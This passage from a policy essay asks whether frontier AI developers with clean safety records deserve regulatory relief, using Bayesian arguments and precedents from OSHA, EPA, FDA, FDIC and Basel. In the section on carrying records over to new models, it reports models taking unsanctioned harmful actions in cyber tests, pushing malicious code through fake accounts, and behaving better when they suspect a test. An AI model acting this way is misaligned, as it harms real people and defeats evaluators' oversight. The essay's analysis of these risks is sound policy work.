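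Letting developers keep their relief after a prompt report would reduce the damage, but the regulator would have to define "prompt" carefully. If the deadline ran from discovery, a developer could meet it without looking hard for incidents. If it ran from the incident, the Medicare report would have come on day 83, and OpenAI would have had a reason to review its logs sooner. The regulator would need to allow more time for incidents that are very hard to detect.

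The earlier calculation also gives a regulator reason to be suspicious if a frontier developer runs large numbers of agents and reports no incidents for a year. In that case, the regulator should inspect the developer's logs.

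## Whether a record carries over to the next model

Even a complete and honest record covers only the models a developer has already run, while relief applies to the ones it runs next. The calculations so far assumed a constant catastrophe rate, which requires future models to be similar to past ones and to do similar work under similar safeguards. This fourth premise of the argument for relief fits frontier developers badly, because they sell each new model largely on capabilities the last one lacked.

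### When old evidence loses value

A regulator can allow for change by giving less weight to older years. Suppose evidence loses half its value every year, so that evidence from t years ago has a weight of 2^(−t). Adding up these weights over n clean years gives

(1 − 2^(−n))/ln 2

years of current evidence. As n grows, this approaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Even an endless clean record is therefore worth at most 1.44 years of current evidence, and five clean years are already worth 1.40.

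This cap also stops the discount from growing. In the gamma-Poisson model, n clean years give a discount of n/(n + β), where β is the prior weight in years. The table compares this discount with the one that applies when evidence loses half its value each year, for the two groups of developers described earlier.

| Clean years | Extreme spread (β = 10), no fading | Extreme spread, halving yearly | Moderate spread (β = 100), no fading | Moderate spread, halving yearly |
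|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 12% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 67% | 13% | 17% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 83% | 13% | 33% | 1.4% |

The one-year half-life is illustrative, but it could arise if a developer releases three models a year and each has a 20% chance of being so different that the old record is irrelevant to it. About half the evidence would then survive each year (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The cap is always 1.44 times the half-life. The discount in the extreme group could reach 30% with a half-life of three years, but could never exceed 5% with a half-life of four months.

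A bad record would also count for less over time. In the extreme group, a developer that caused a catastrophe after a long clean record would have an estimated rate of 9.6% a year. Five years later the estimate would fall to about 1.1%, close to the group average of 1%. A regulator could discount catastrophes more slowly than clean years, but it would need a reason to think that the causes of a catastrophe last longer than the causes of a good record.

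### How much changes between models

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, last year's safety record comes from models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

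Capabilities may also be advancing faster than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises METR's estimate that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. If the estimate is right, a half-life that suited the models of 2024 would be too long now.

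A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, so safety evidence doesn't necessarily lose half its value every 3.6 months. The bigger problem for a safety record is a new model that can cause a kind of harm its predecessors couldn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, but that two of its successors beat it in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

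AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results overstate what an ordinary user could do. Other tests found a less abrupt change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard hacking challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the hardest ones.

If a catastrophe requires breaking into a well-defended network, careful and careless developers alike will have clean records while their models can't do it. The likelihood ratio is 1 however long those records are, so they are not evidence of care. The relevant exposure begins only when a model becomes capable of the harm. AISI first saw a model complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. If the count starts there, six developers had at most about four developer-years between them by December. By the rule of three, a clean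 record over that time would put an upper bound of 75% a year on each developer's rate of such catastrophes.

A new model can also behave much better than the last one. Suppose one model breaks out of its sandbox, the environment meant to confine it, in 40% of test scenarios, and its successor does so in 4%. A regulator relying on the first model's record would judge the successor far too harshly.

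A new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). But in AISI's simulations, it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Models that suspect a test

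Nearly all the evidence about a new model comes from tests, because few people have used it yet. This evidence is current, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal states for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how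 this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A clean record could be much weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves differently when it identifies a scenario as a test. Suppose a safe model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios and an unsafe one in 20%. A clean result across twenty scenarios is then about 71 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. If the unsafe model identifies 43% of scenarios as tests and behaves exactly like the safe model in those, the clean result is only 10 times as likely from the safe model. At 96%, it is only 1.2 times as likely, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

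It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a cyber test. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

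In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. A regulator should therefore give a failed test more weight than a clean one.

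Incidents in real use are less prone to this problem, but they take time to appear. A developer that releases three models a year gets only about four months of experience with each before releasing the next.

### The organisation's record

Advocates of relief can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the record belongs to the developer, whose security team, review procedures and testers stay in place when the model changes. If those safeguards prevented catastrophes with earlier models, they may do so with the next one.

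In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a broader case for regulating developers rather than models. They propose that the law cover companies that meet a threshold, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than their models. Some serious risks also have little to do with any model's properties. For example, a spy could steal a valuable algorithm, an insider could sabotage a safety system, or the company could quietly abolish a safeguard.

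They also ask what would count as a new model, since developers often adjust or combine existing ones. The answer also matters for relief, because if a record started again with each new model, developers would have a reason to call every model an update.

However, Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue for trusting companies with good records, and part of their reasoning counts against it. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, though even so, the US Food and Drug Administration has piloted company-based pre-approval for medical software. If an AI developer is more like a bank, a regulator has good reason to judge the whole company, but also to keep watching it. A failure could also spread between models, for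 example if a developer used a misaligned model to build its successor.

The value of an organisation's record therefore depends on which of its practices last. Written procedures and automated tests can stay in use after the people who created them leave. OpenAI, for instance, checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. But such checks cover only known attacks, and finding new ones depends more on skilled staff. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason for it, shows how quickly a company can lose such staff.

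Competition puts the most pressure on practices that slow a release, especially those a company can change on its own. According to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company has changed its review process and its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. These changes may well be improvements, but they mean that a clean record under the company's own policy isn't measured against the same standard throughout.

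New capabilities can make a test obsolete even if the developer tests just as carefully. AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy test, longer than METR's doubling time, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. Security around model weights probably carries over better, because a thief's route into a company's servers depends less on which model is stored there, although thieves can also use more capable models.

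A regulator could reflect these differences by letting some kinds of evidence lose weight faster than others. Suppose evidence about security has a half-life of five years, evidence about model behaviour has a half-life of six months, and the prior weight is ten years for both. Five clean years would then earn a discount of about 27% for catastrophes caused by poor security, but only 7% for those caused by model behaviour. The same record would be a better argument for less frequent security audits than for less testing of new models.

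### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Software engineers face the same problem when they update a safety-critical system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to argue from a self-driving car's safe operation before a change to its safety afterwards. Their argument needs an assumption of improvement, meaning some level of confidence that the change left the car at least as safe as before.

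A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Let C be the assessor's confidence that the old version's catastrophe rate is below some limit, and let φ be the confidence that the new version's rate is no higher than the old one's. If both beliefs are true, the new version also meets the limit. The probability that both are true is at least

C + φ − 1,

however the two beliefs are related. If C is 95% and φ is 90%, the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the new version. Each further release subtracts another 10 percentage points, so after five releases the guaranteed confidence is only 45%. To keep it at 90% after five releases, the assessor would have to be 99% sure of each improvement.

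AI developers would struggle to justify such confidence. The safer model has to have a lower rate of catastrophe, not just better scores on some tests, and GPT-6 Astra's mixed results show how a model can improve on tests without becoming less likely to cause a catastrophe. Growing capability can also outweigh better behaviour. A model that attempts an attack half as often as its predecessor, but is ten times as likely to succeed, is five times as dangerous. Customers may also give the new model more access, and so more opportunities to cause harm.

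Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a more structured approach in templates they wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. For each change to a system that uses machine learning, the developer must argue that the change is adequate, that staff implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. The developer must also look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. A regulator using this approach would ask an AI developer to explain why its safety record still applies to each new model.

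Anthropic already uses its history in a similar way, arguing in its August report that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. But this is one of four supporting claims, and the others concern training and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models could change suddenly as they grow. Outside scrutiny of this argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own document when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR.

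How much of a record can carry over also depends on its detail. Salako and Muhammad show that records that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. "Five years without an incident" contains even less detail. If a developer also recorded which model it was running, what access the model had and which safeguards were active, a regulator could pick out the periods most like the planned release.

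A developer can also gather new evidence while limiting the harm from a mistake. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages, expanding their use as evidence of safe operation accumulates. An AI developer could similarly release a new model to a few customers first and restrict the model's access to other systems. Expanding access more slowly would give the developer better evidence, but it would lose more time to competitors.

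## Regulators that rewarded good records

Regulators have already tried several forms of relief that a frontier developer might ask for. Two American agencies excused firms with good records from routine inspections, and a third tried to approve medical software based on an assessment of the company that made it. Bank regulators charged most American banks nothing for deposit insurance for about a decade, and they still let banks hold less capital if their risk models pass a yearly test. The records used in these schemes differed greatly in how much evidence they could provide.

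### Fewer inspections for exemplary workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. Member sites are exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes how a site qualifies for the programs. The site needs a safety management system that has run for at least a year, no open enforcement action, and no wilful violation in the past three years. Its injury and illness rates must also be below its industry's average for at least one of the latest three years. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site, checking its injury records and interviewing workers. OSHA revisits sites with the top status, called Star, every three to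 five years.

A site can pass the injury test by luck. Suppose a site has 145 workers, the median for members in 2008, and its industry averages four injuries a year per 100 workers. Sites of that size with average risk would average about 17 injuries in three years, and about half of them would record a rate below the industry average. Nearly a quarter of sites that were 20% more dangerous would too. Telling safe sites from dangerous ones therefore depends mostly on the visit, which can miss a lot. In May 2009 OSHA announced Star status for a packaging plant in Wisconsin. Five months later an explosion killed a worker there, and inspectors found 29 serious violations. The Center for Public Integrity's *Model workplaces not always so safe* (2011) quotes the Labor Department's explanation that the entry evaluation is "not a comprehensive safety and health investigation".

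GAO counted 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Five of those sites withdrew and OSHA put five on conditional status for a year. Seventeen stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatal accidents, and OSHA had not finished investigating the other three. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, counted at least 80 deaths between 2000 and 2011 and reported that investigators had found serious violations in at least 47 of the cases. The Center also reported, in *OSHA acknowledges database fatal accidents incomplete* (2011), that at least 15 deaths were missing from the database OSHA used to monitor the programme.

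These deaths alone do not show that OSHA had admitted unusually dangerous workplaces. GAO's figures imply that member sites had an average of roughly 700,000 workers over the period, so 32 deaths in under six years is a little less than one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. The comparison overstates the programme's safety, because the list of deaths was incomplete and the national figure includes farming, logging and other deadly work that few members do.

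The deaths are stronger evidence that OSHA was slow to remove members. In May 2001 it reapproved a Weyerhaeuser plant in Oklahoma where a paper machine had crushed a worker to death two years earlier. Less than two months later another worker died in the same way, and OSHA found the same violations. It removed the plant in 2003. At a Bayer chemical plant in Texas, OSHA renewed the membership after a spill, and again after an explosion and a fatal chemical release. It asked the company to withdraw only after another explosion, and it readmitted the plant the next year. A regional official said that no single inspection had indicated a significant deficiency, but that the inspections "added together showed an overall weakness". ISHN's *Close scrutiny and questions when a VPP site has a fatality* reports that seven workers died at five member refineries after mid-2007, and that all five refineries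 kept their membership.

Four years after GAO's audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found similar problems. Of 1,834 members, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited another 79 for serious violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals, and 55 of those remained members with no change in status. The rules allowed a site with high injury rates to stay for up to six years, because OSHA could take three or four years to establish that the rates were high and the site then had two more to reduce them.

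OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors and that a site above the average was not necessarily failing its workers. Hallowell and colleagues found that changes in injury rates are almost entirely random, which supports OSHA on this point. A regulator that expelled sites after one bad year would mostly be punishing bad luck. But the same randomness also makes a low rate a poor reason to admit a site.

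OSHA tightened the rules of its Voluntary Protection Programs. From May 2013 it changed a site's status to inactive within ten days of opening an inspection into a death or catastrophe, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Model Workplaces* describes a policy of automatic removal after work-related deaths or particularly serious violations. The programme is still running, and Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) reports that a revised manual took effect in June 2026. The manual requires seven elements in a site's safety system and adds two levels of recognition, Elite and Emeritus.

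### Did membership make workplaces safer?

Supporters have some evidence that the programme works. OSHA officials told GAO that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. Butterball, a poultry company with five plants in the programme, reported that injuries and compensation costs fell significantly after it joined. Some employees said that membership had led to fixes for hazards they had complained about for years. OSHA's own review of the programme (OSHA 2011) found that staff were committed to the belief that it worked.

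The 50% figure may only show that the programme admits sites that were already safe. To measure the programme's effect, OSHA would have to compare members, before and after they joined, with similar sites that never did. GAO found that OSHA had never done this. OSHA commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study ignored other possible causes of a fall in injuries.

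The reported rates were also doubtful. A site's reported rate differed from the one OSHA found on its visit in 35% of the cases GAO could compare. One site reported zero when the true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. In a later sample of 63 evaluations, chosen by judgment rather than at random, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 60% of the rates were wrong by more than half. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure them not to report injuries. Experience rating creates the same problem in workers' compensation.

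A program that only identifies safer workplaces, without improving them, might still help OSHA decide where to send inspectors. If members really are safer, OSHA can prevent more injuries by inspecting other workplaces. Supporters make this argument, citing a trade union estimate that inspectors would need 129 years to visit every American workplace.

But the exemption frees little of inspectors' time. At that rate, the 2,174 member sites of 2008 would have received about 17 visits a year between them. Many were large chemical plants and other sites that OSHA would inspect more often than average, but even a rate ten times higher would mean only about 170 visits. In the 2008 fiscal year OSHA approved 230 new sites. With three to five staff spending four days at each, those reviews took roughly 2,800 to 4,600 staff-days. The programme may well have used more of inspectors' time than it saved,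 unless volunteers from other member companies did much of the reviewing. A frontier regulator could have the same problem even with only six firms to inspect, since vetting them carefully for relief could take as much staff time as the audits it replaced.

### Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed OSHA's model when it set up Performance Track in 2000. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) gives the fullest account of the program. To join, a facility needed an environmental management system, some past environmental improvements, a plan for communicating with its community, and usually four commitments to go beyond what the law required. It also needed a good compliance record, with no criminal conviction for an environmental offence in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.

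In return, the EPA made the facility a low priority for routine inspections. Members could also file some air pollution reports less often and store hazardous waste for two or three times as long as usual. The EPA estimated in 2004 that the savings were only about $1,350 a year per facility. In a 2006 survey, the regulatory benefits ranked last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

The EPA screened applicants using a 29-page form and its enforcement databases, without visiting them, and admitted 783 of 1,044 (75%). Four OSHA regions that kept records for VPP approved between 83% and 99%. When EPA staff visited 24 members in 2003, they found that 15 had substandard management systems. The next year the agency began requiring an independent audit of each applicant's system, and such problems became less common. This is some of the best evidence from these schemes that outside verification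 works.

According to the EPA's final progress report, members' achievements included cutting water use by 2.87 billion gallons and hazardous waste by 68,146 tons. Many of the improvements were in unregulated areas. But using less water and energy also saves money, so some members would probably have made the same changes anyway, as non-members surely did.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2007) reviewed the programme and recommended that the EPA start judging members on their compliance and toxic releases. Only two of the 30 facilities it assessed had met all their commitments. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that the facilities had met more than half of all their commitments.

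The review also found that 22 of 27 member facilities released less toxic pollution than their sector's average, and 22 of 35 had better compliance than average. The EPA took this as proof that members led their peers. But a few very large polluters can raise a sector's average toxic releases well above what a typical facility emits, so a facility can be below average without leading its peers. And 13 of the 35 facilities had worse compliance than average, although members needed a good compliance record to join.

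Coglianese and Nash did find signs that the screening worked. In two of their three statistical models, the applicants the EPA admitted released about three million pounds less toxic pollution than those that it rejected or that withdrew, although the EPA had not used those data to choose them. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the comparison accounted for how toxic each chemical was and how many people it could reach. On that measure, 64% of the 129 members that reported toxic releases were in the riskier half of all reporting facilities. The rankings don't adjust for facility size, so a large, well-run plant can score badly.

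Coglianese and Nash also compared five members with five similar facilities that had never applied, and surveyed thousands of others. Members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups. *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* concludes that members were decent environmental actors but reports no evidence that they systematically outperformed similar facilities. A regulator of AI developers could make the same mistake if it gave relief to the company that published the most and attended the most meetings.

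The EPA closed the programme in 2009, soon after a change of administration. The new administrator, Lisa Jackson, said only that it had been developed "in a different era", but she had earlier called it window-dressing. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had called it a charade in an investigation, and some EPA staff also thought it took resources from ordinary regulation.

The evidence for VPP was not much better, but the program survived. When the Obama administration tried to cut its funding, the members' association and supporters in Congress resisted, and the administration gave in. Members of both parties wanted to make the program permanent. Firms that receive relief have a reason to defend it, so a scheme's survival is weak evidence that it works. Frontier developers would have a stronger reason to defend relief, because it would be worth far more to them than $1,350 a year.

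### Certifying the company instead of the product

In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a pilot program closer to a faster review for trusted AI developers. The program, called Software Precertification (Pre-Cert), was for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Companies update such software frequently, and the FDA doubted that a process designed for hardware could keep up. It chose nine of more than 100 interested companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

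The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether it had a "proactive culture". Its working model proposed two levels of certification. A company that met the standards but had a limited track record could release some low-risk software without review. One with an established track record could do the same with some moderate-risk software. Few regulators have proposed tying relief so explicitly to a company's record. Riskier products would get a shorter review, and the FDA would monitor how products performed after release.

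The FDA tested the idea on products it had already reviewed in the ordinary way. It checked whether an appraisal of the company, plus a shorter set of documents about the product, would have given reviewers the information they needed. This was a sensible first step because a mistake in a retrospective test harms no patients. But the test could show only whether the new procedure would have supported the old decision, not whether certified companies go on to make safer products.

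Nine companies were also too few to validate the FDA's appraisal. A method that was wrong 28% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of judging all nine correctly. The companies had volunteered, so they may have been unusually confident in their practices.

American law was a more immediate obstacle. It generally requires the FDA to judge the device, and the agency had no power to judge the manufacturer instead. Senators including Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the pilot was legal. The FDA therefore ran its live tests through an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, which limited the products it could include. In its closing report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation.

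The pilot therefore ended without showing whether the idea was good or bad, and supporters can fairly say that the FDA never got to try it properly. But the later bankruptcy of Pear Therapeutics illustrates a weakness. Pear filed in April 2023 and sold its products to other companies. A certificate based on Pear's staff and practices would have given patients little information about those products under their new owners.

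### Ten years of free deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. From 1993 it charged riskier banks more, sorting them by how much capital they had and how examiners rated them. A 1996 law largely barred it from charging banks in the best category as long as the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. Few banks were failing, so the fund stayed above that level, and more than 90% of banks paid nothing until the law changed in 2006.

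This relief depended on both the bank's own record and the industry's. Across the industry, no insured bank failed between late June 2004 and early February 2007. With about 8,800 banks, that is roughly 23,000 bank-years without a failure, almost a thousand times the exposure that six frontier developers accumulate in four years. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual failure rate is about one bank in 7,600.

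In 2010 about one bank in 50 failed, a rate 150 times the upper bound. The clean record was accurate, public and very long, but it was a poor guide to later failures because the banks' failures were not independent. Thousands of banks had lent against the same rising property market, so their risks rose together when prices fell.

Supervisors' ratings of individual banks gave little warning either. IndyMac, a California lender, had the second-best of five supervisory ratings in 2007. It failed in July 2008, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of about $12 billion. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit. Almost 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, at a total cost of about $73 billion.

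The policy had a reasonable defence. Banks had rebuilt the fund after the failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, and charging them more when it was full would have left them less to lend. Examiners also continued to supervise the banks that paid no premium. Insured depositors lost nothing in the crisis. The surviving banks refilled the fund, partly by paying about $46 billion in premiums up to three years in advance, and its balance was positive again in 2011.

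But banks paid nothing when they could most easily afford premiums, then faced large bills during a recession. The FDIC later simulated its fund from 1950 to 2010 and found that a steady premium averaging about 8.5 cents per $100 would have kept the fund positive through both banking crises. The FDIC now aims for a fund of 2% of insured deposits. Since 2007 even the safest banks have owed a premium, although credits for past payments at first covered much of it.

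### Testing banks' risk models

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, began letting banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. To catch banks whose models understated their risk, the Committee adopted the best statistical test in any of these schemes.

Each day the bank's model estimates its value at risk, a loss that the bank's actual losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year. Under the 1996 rule, a bank with four or fewer exceptions was in the green zone and had to hold capital of at least three times its average ten-day value at risk. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red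 zone, where the multiplier was 4, so it needed a third more capital than it would have in the green zone.

| True chance of an exception each day | Expected exceptions a year | Chance of a green result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A green result is about seven times as likely from an accurate model as from one with a 3% exception rate. One year of trading therefore provides much stronger evidence about a bank's model than five clean years provide about whether a developer's catastrophe rate is 0.1% or 1%, where the likelihood ratio was 1.05. But about one accurate model in nine falls outside the green zone, and a model with twice the proper exception rate passes 44% of the time.

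Banks are not meant to have a spotless record, because even an accurate model has only an 8% chance of a year with no exceptions. A bank that never has any is probably overstating its risk, which costs it money because its capital requirement rises with the estimate. Understating risk leads to more exceptions, which are hard to hide because supervisors can compare the model's estimates with the bank's daily trading results.

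The test cannot check the extreme tail of losses. It counts exceptions without regard to their size, so a loss just over the limit counts the same as one 50 times larger. A year also has too few days to estimate much rarer losses, so for those the test provides evidence as weak as a developer's clean record.

During the financial crisis, the test clearly identified a failing model at UBS, a Swiss bank that reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. By then, UBS's 2007 losses on American mortgages had already reached about $18.7 billion. A bank can also lower its estimated risk by changing the model. In January 2012, JPMorgan adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk of the unit behind the "London Whale" trades. Those trades went on to lose about $6 billion.

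The Committee kept the test but stopped relying on value at risk alone. It first added a capital charge based on a period of market stress. Its later rules set capital using expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which, unlike value at risk, depends on how large those losses are. Banks still count exceptions to check their models, and supervisors can withdraw permission to use a model for a trading desk that has too many.

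### What separated the better schemes from the worse

| Scheme | Frequency of the recorded events | Outside verification | Removal of relief | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | Several injuries a year at a typical site; deaths rare | Visit before entry, then every three to five years | Up to six years for high injury rates; faster after deaths since 2013 | Explosion or toxic release at one site |
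| Performance Track | Continuous emissions; occasional violations | No visit before entry; independent audit from 2004 | At the EPA's discretion, with renewal every three years | Serious pollution around one facility |
| Pre-Cert | Software faults, at a rate the pilot never established | FDA appraisal of the company | Planned but never tested | Injury to many users of one product |
| Deposit insurance | No failures for over two years, then hundreds | Regular bank examinations | Reclassification twice a year | About $73 billion across the industry |
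| Basel backtesting | About 2.5 exceptions a year expected | Supervisors can check daily trading results | Capital rises by a set formula | Failure of a major bank |

Basel comes out best on the first three comparisons. The event is frequent enough to test, outsiders can verify it, and the bank can look up the penalty for a bad record in a fixed table. OSHA also had frequent events, but it relied on employers' self-reported numbers and left removal largely to regional officials, who had approved the sites and had targets for recruiting new ones. Harrington's model relies on the threat of demotion, which is weak if a site can stay in the programme after several deaths.

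Deposit insurance had good verification, with regular bank examinations and FDIC reclassification possible twice a year, but ratings and premiums still changed too late. Bank failures were too rare in good times to reveal the danger, and because banks could fail from common causes, thousands of separate records were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The same could be true of the records of frontier developers that share training methods, safeguards and suppliers.

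These mistakes mattered more where the worst possible loss was larger. If OSHA exempts the wrong factory, the skipped inspection might have saved lives, but the harm is usually confined to one site and the agency can change its rules afterwards. The FDIC's mistake cost far more, though it could recover the money because most banks survived to pay higher premiums. After a catastrophe, a handful of AI developers might not be able to refill a fund this way, and higher premiums could not reverse the deaths.

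## Conditions under which relief could be justified

Even a scheme that avoided these mistakes would have to save more than it risked. Relief pays if the yearly saving S exceeds the added yearly probability of a catastrophe, Δp, multiplied by the loss L:

S > Δp × L.

Suppose lighter duties would save $50 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An added catastrophe risk of one in 20,000 a year would cancel the saving. No safety record could reveal a change that small. By the rule of three, just showing that a rate is below one in 20,000 a year takes 60,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 10,000 years for six developers.

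Whether the saving from relief justifies the added risk depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. For a loss of $1 billion, California's threshold for property damage, a saving of $50 million would offset an added risk of up to one in 20. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives $16 trillion as the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. For a loss that large, the same saving would offset an added risk of only one in 320,000. A larger saving would offset more risk, and a faster review might be worth $1 billion to a developer. But part of that gain would be business taken from competitors, which a regulator should not count as a saving to society.

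A clean record affects this calculation only indirectly. Let p be the developer's catastrophe rate under full duties and r the fraction by which relief would raise it, so that Δp = pr. If p is 1% a year, relief is justified only if r is below 0.5%. Five clean years lower the estimate of p to 0.95% in the earlier group with a moderate spread and to 0.67% in the one with an extreme spread, which raises the limit on r to 0.53% and 0.75% respectively. The regulator mainly needs to know r, which depends on how much harm the duty prevents. The record contains almost no information about r because the developer compiled it while the duty was in force.

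The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that succeeded the Great American AI Act draft in July, contains a similar test. Licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers reduce risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. But because the test compares total benefits with total risks, a hugely beneficial model could pass even if its developer had dropped a cheap safeguard that prevented far more harm than it cost.

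Relief can be easy to justify when harms are small and frequent. Suppose a developer has about 20 service outages a year, each costing customers $100,000, and auditing its reliability yearly instead of quarterly would save $2 million a year. Relief is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 20 extra outages a year. If it doubled the rate to 40, the regulator would soon notice, because a year with 40 outages is more than 2,000 times as likely at that rate as at the original 20. It could then restore the quarterly audits. Even if outages tripled, a year of relief would produce a net loss of only $2 million.

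### Which duties a clean record could relax

Some duties produce the safety record, such as reporting incidents, giving evaluators access and protecting whistleblowers. If a developer no longer had these duties, its record could stay clean even if incidents occurred, and it would then qualify for more relief. A clean record therefore cannot justify relaxing them.

| Duty | Purpose | Could a clean record justify relaxing it? |
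|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, access for evaluators, whistleblower protection | Producing the record | No |
| Testing of new models | Finding dangers that earlier models did not have | No, because the record covers only earlier models |
| Security for model weights, monitoring of agents | Preventing harm directly | No, but a developer could substitute a safeguard that works as well |
| Routine audits | Noticing when a careful company becomes careless | Perhaps, if surprise audits continue |
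| Duplicate paperwork | None beyond the first filing | Yes, but so could any other record |

If one filing repeats another, r is zero and any saving justifies dropping the duplicate. California's SB 813 takes this approach by requiring the state to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already commissioned to meet similar requirements.

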